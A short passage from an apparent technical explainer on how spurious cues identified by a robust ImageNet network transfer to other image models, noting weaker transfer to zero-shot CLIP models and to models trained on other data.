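The robust network also reveals less about models trained on different data. The class-by-class gaps of zero-shot CLIP models correlated least with those of the other models. CLIP lost much of its advantage on images without spurious cues after researchers trained a new output head for it on ImageNet. The transfer experiments, which date from 2020 to 2023, gave their strongest results for networks that learned from ImageNet labels. An auditor whose model learned from other images would need to repeat the tests on that model before relying on a list of cues from a robust ImageNet network.
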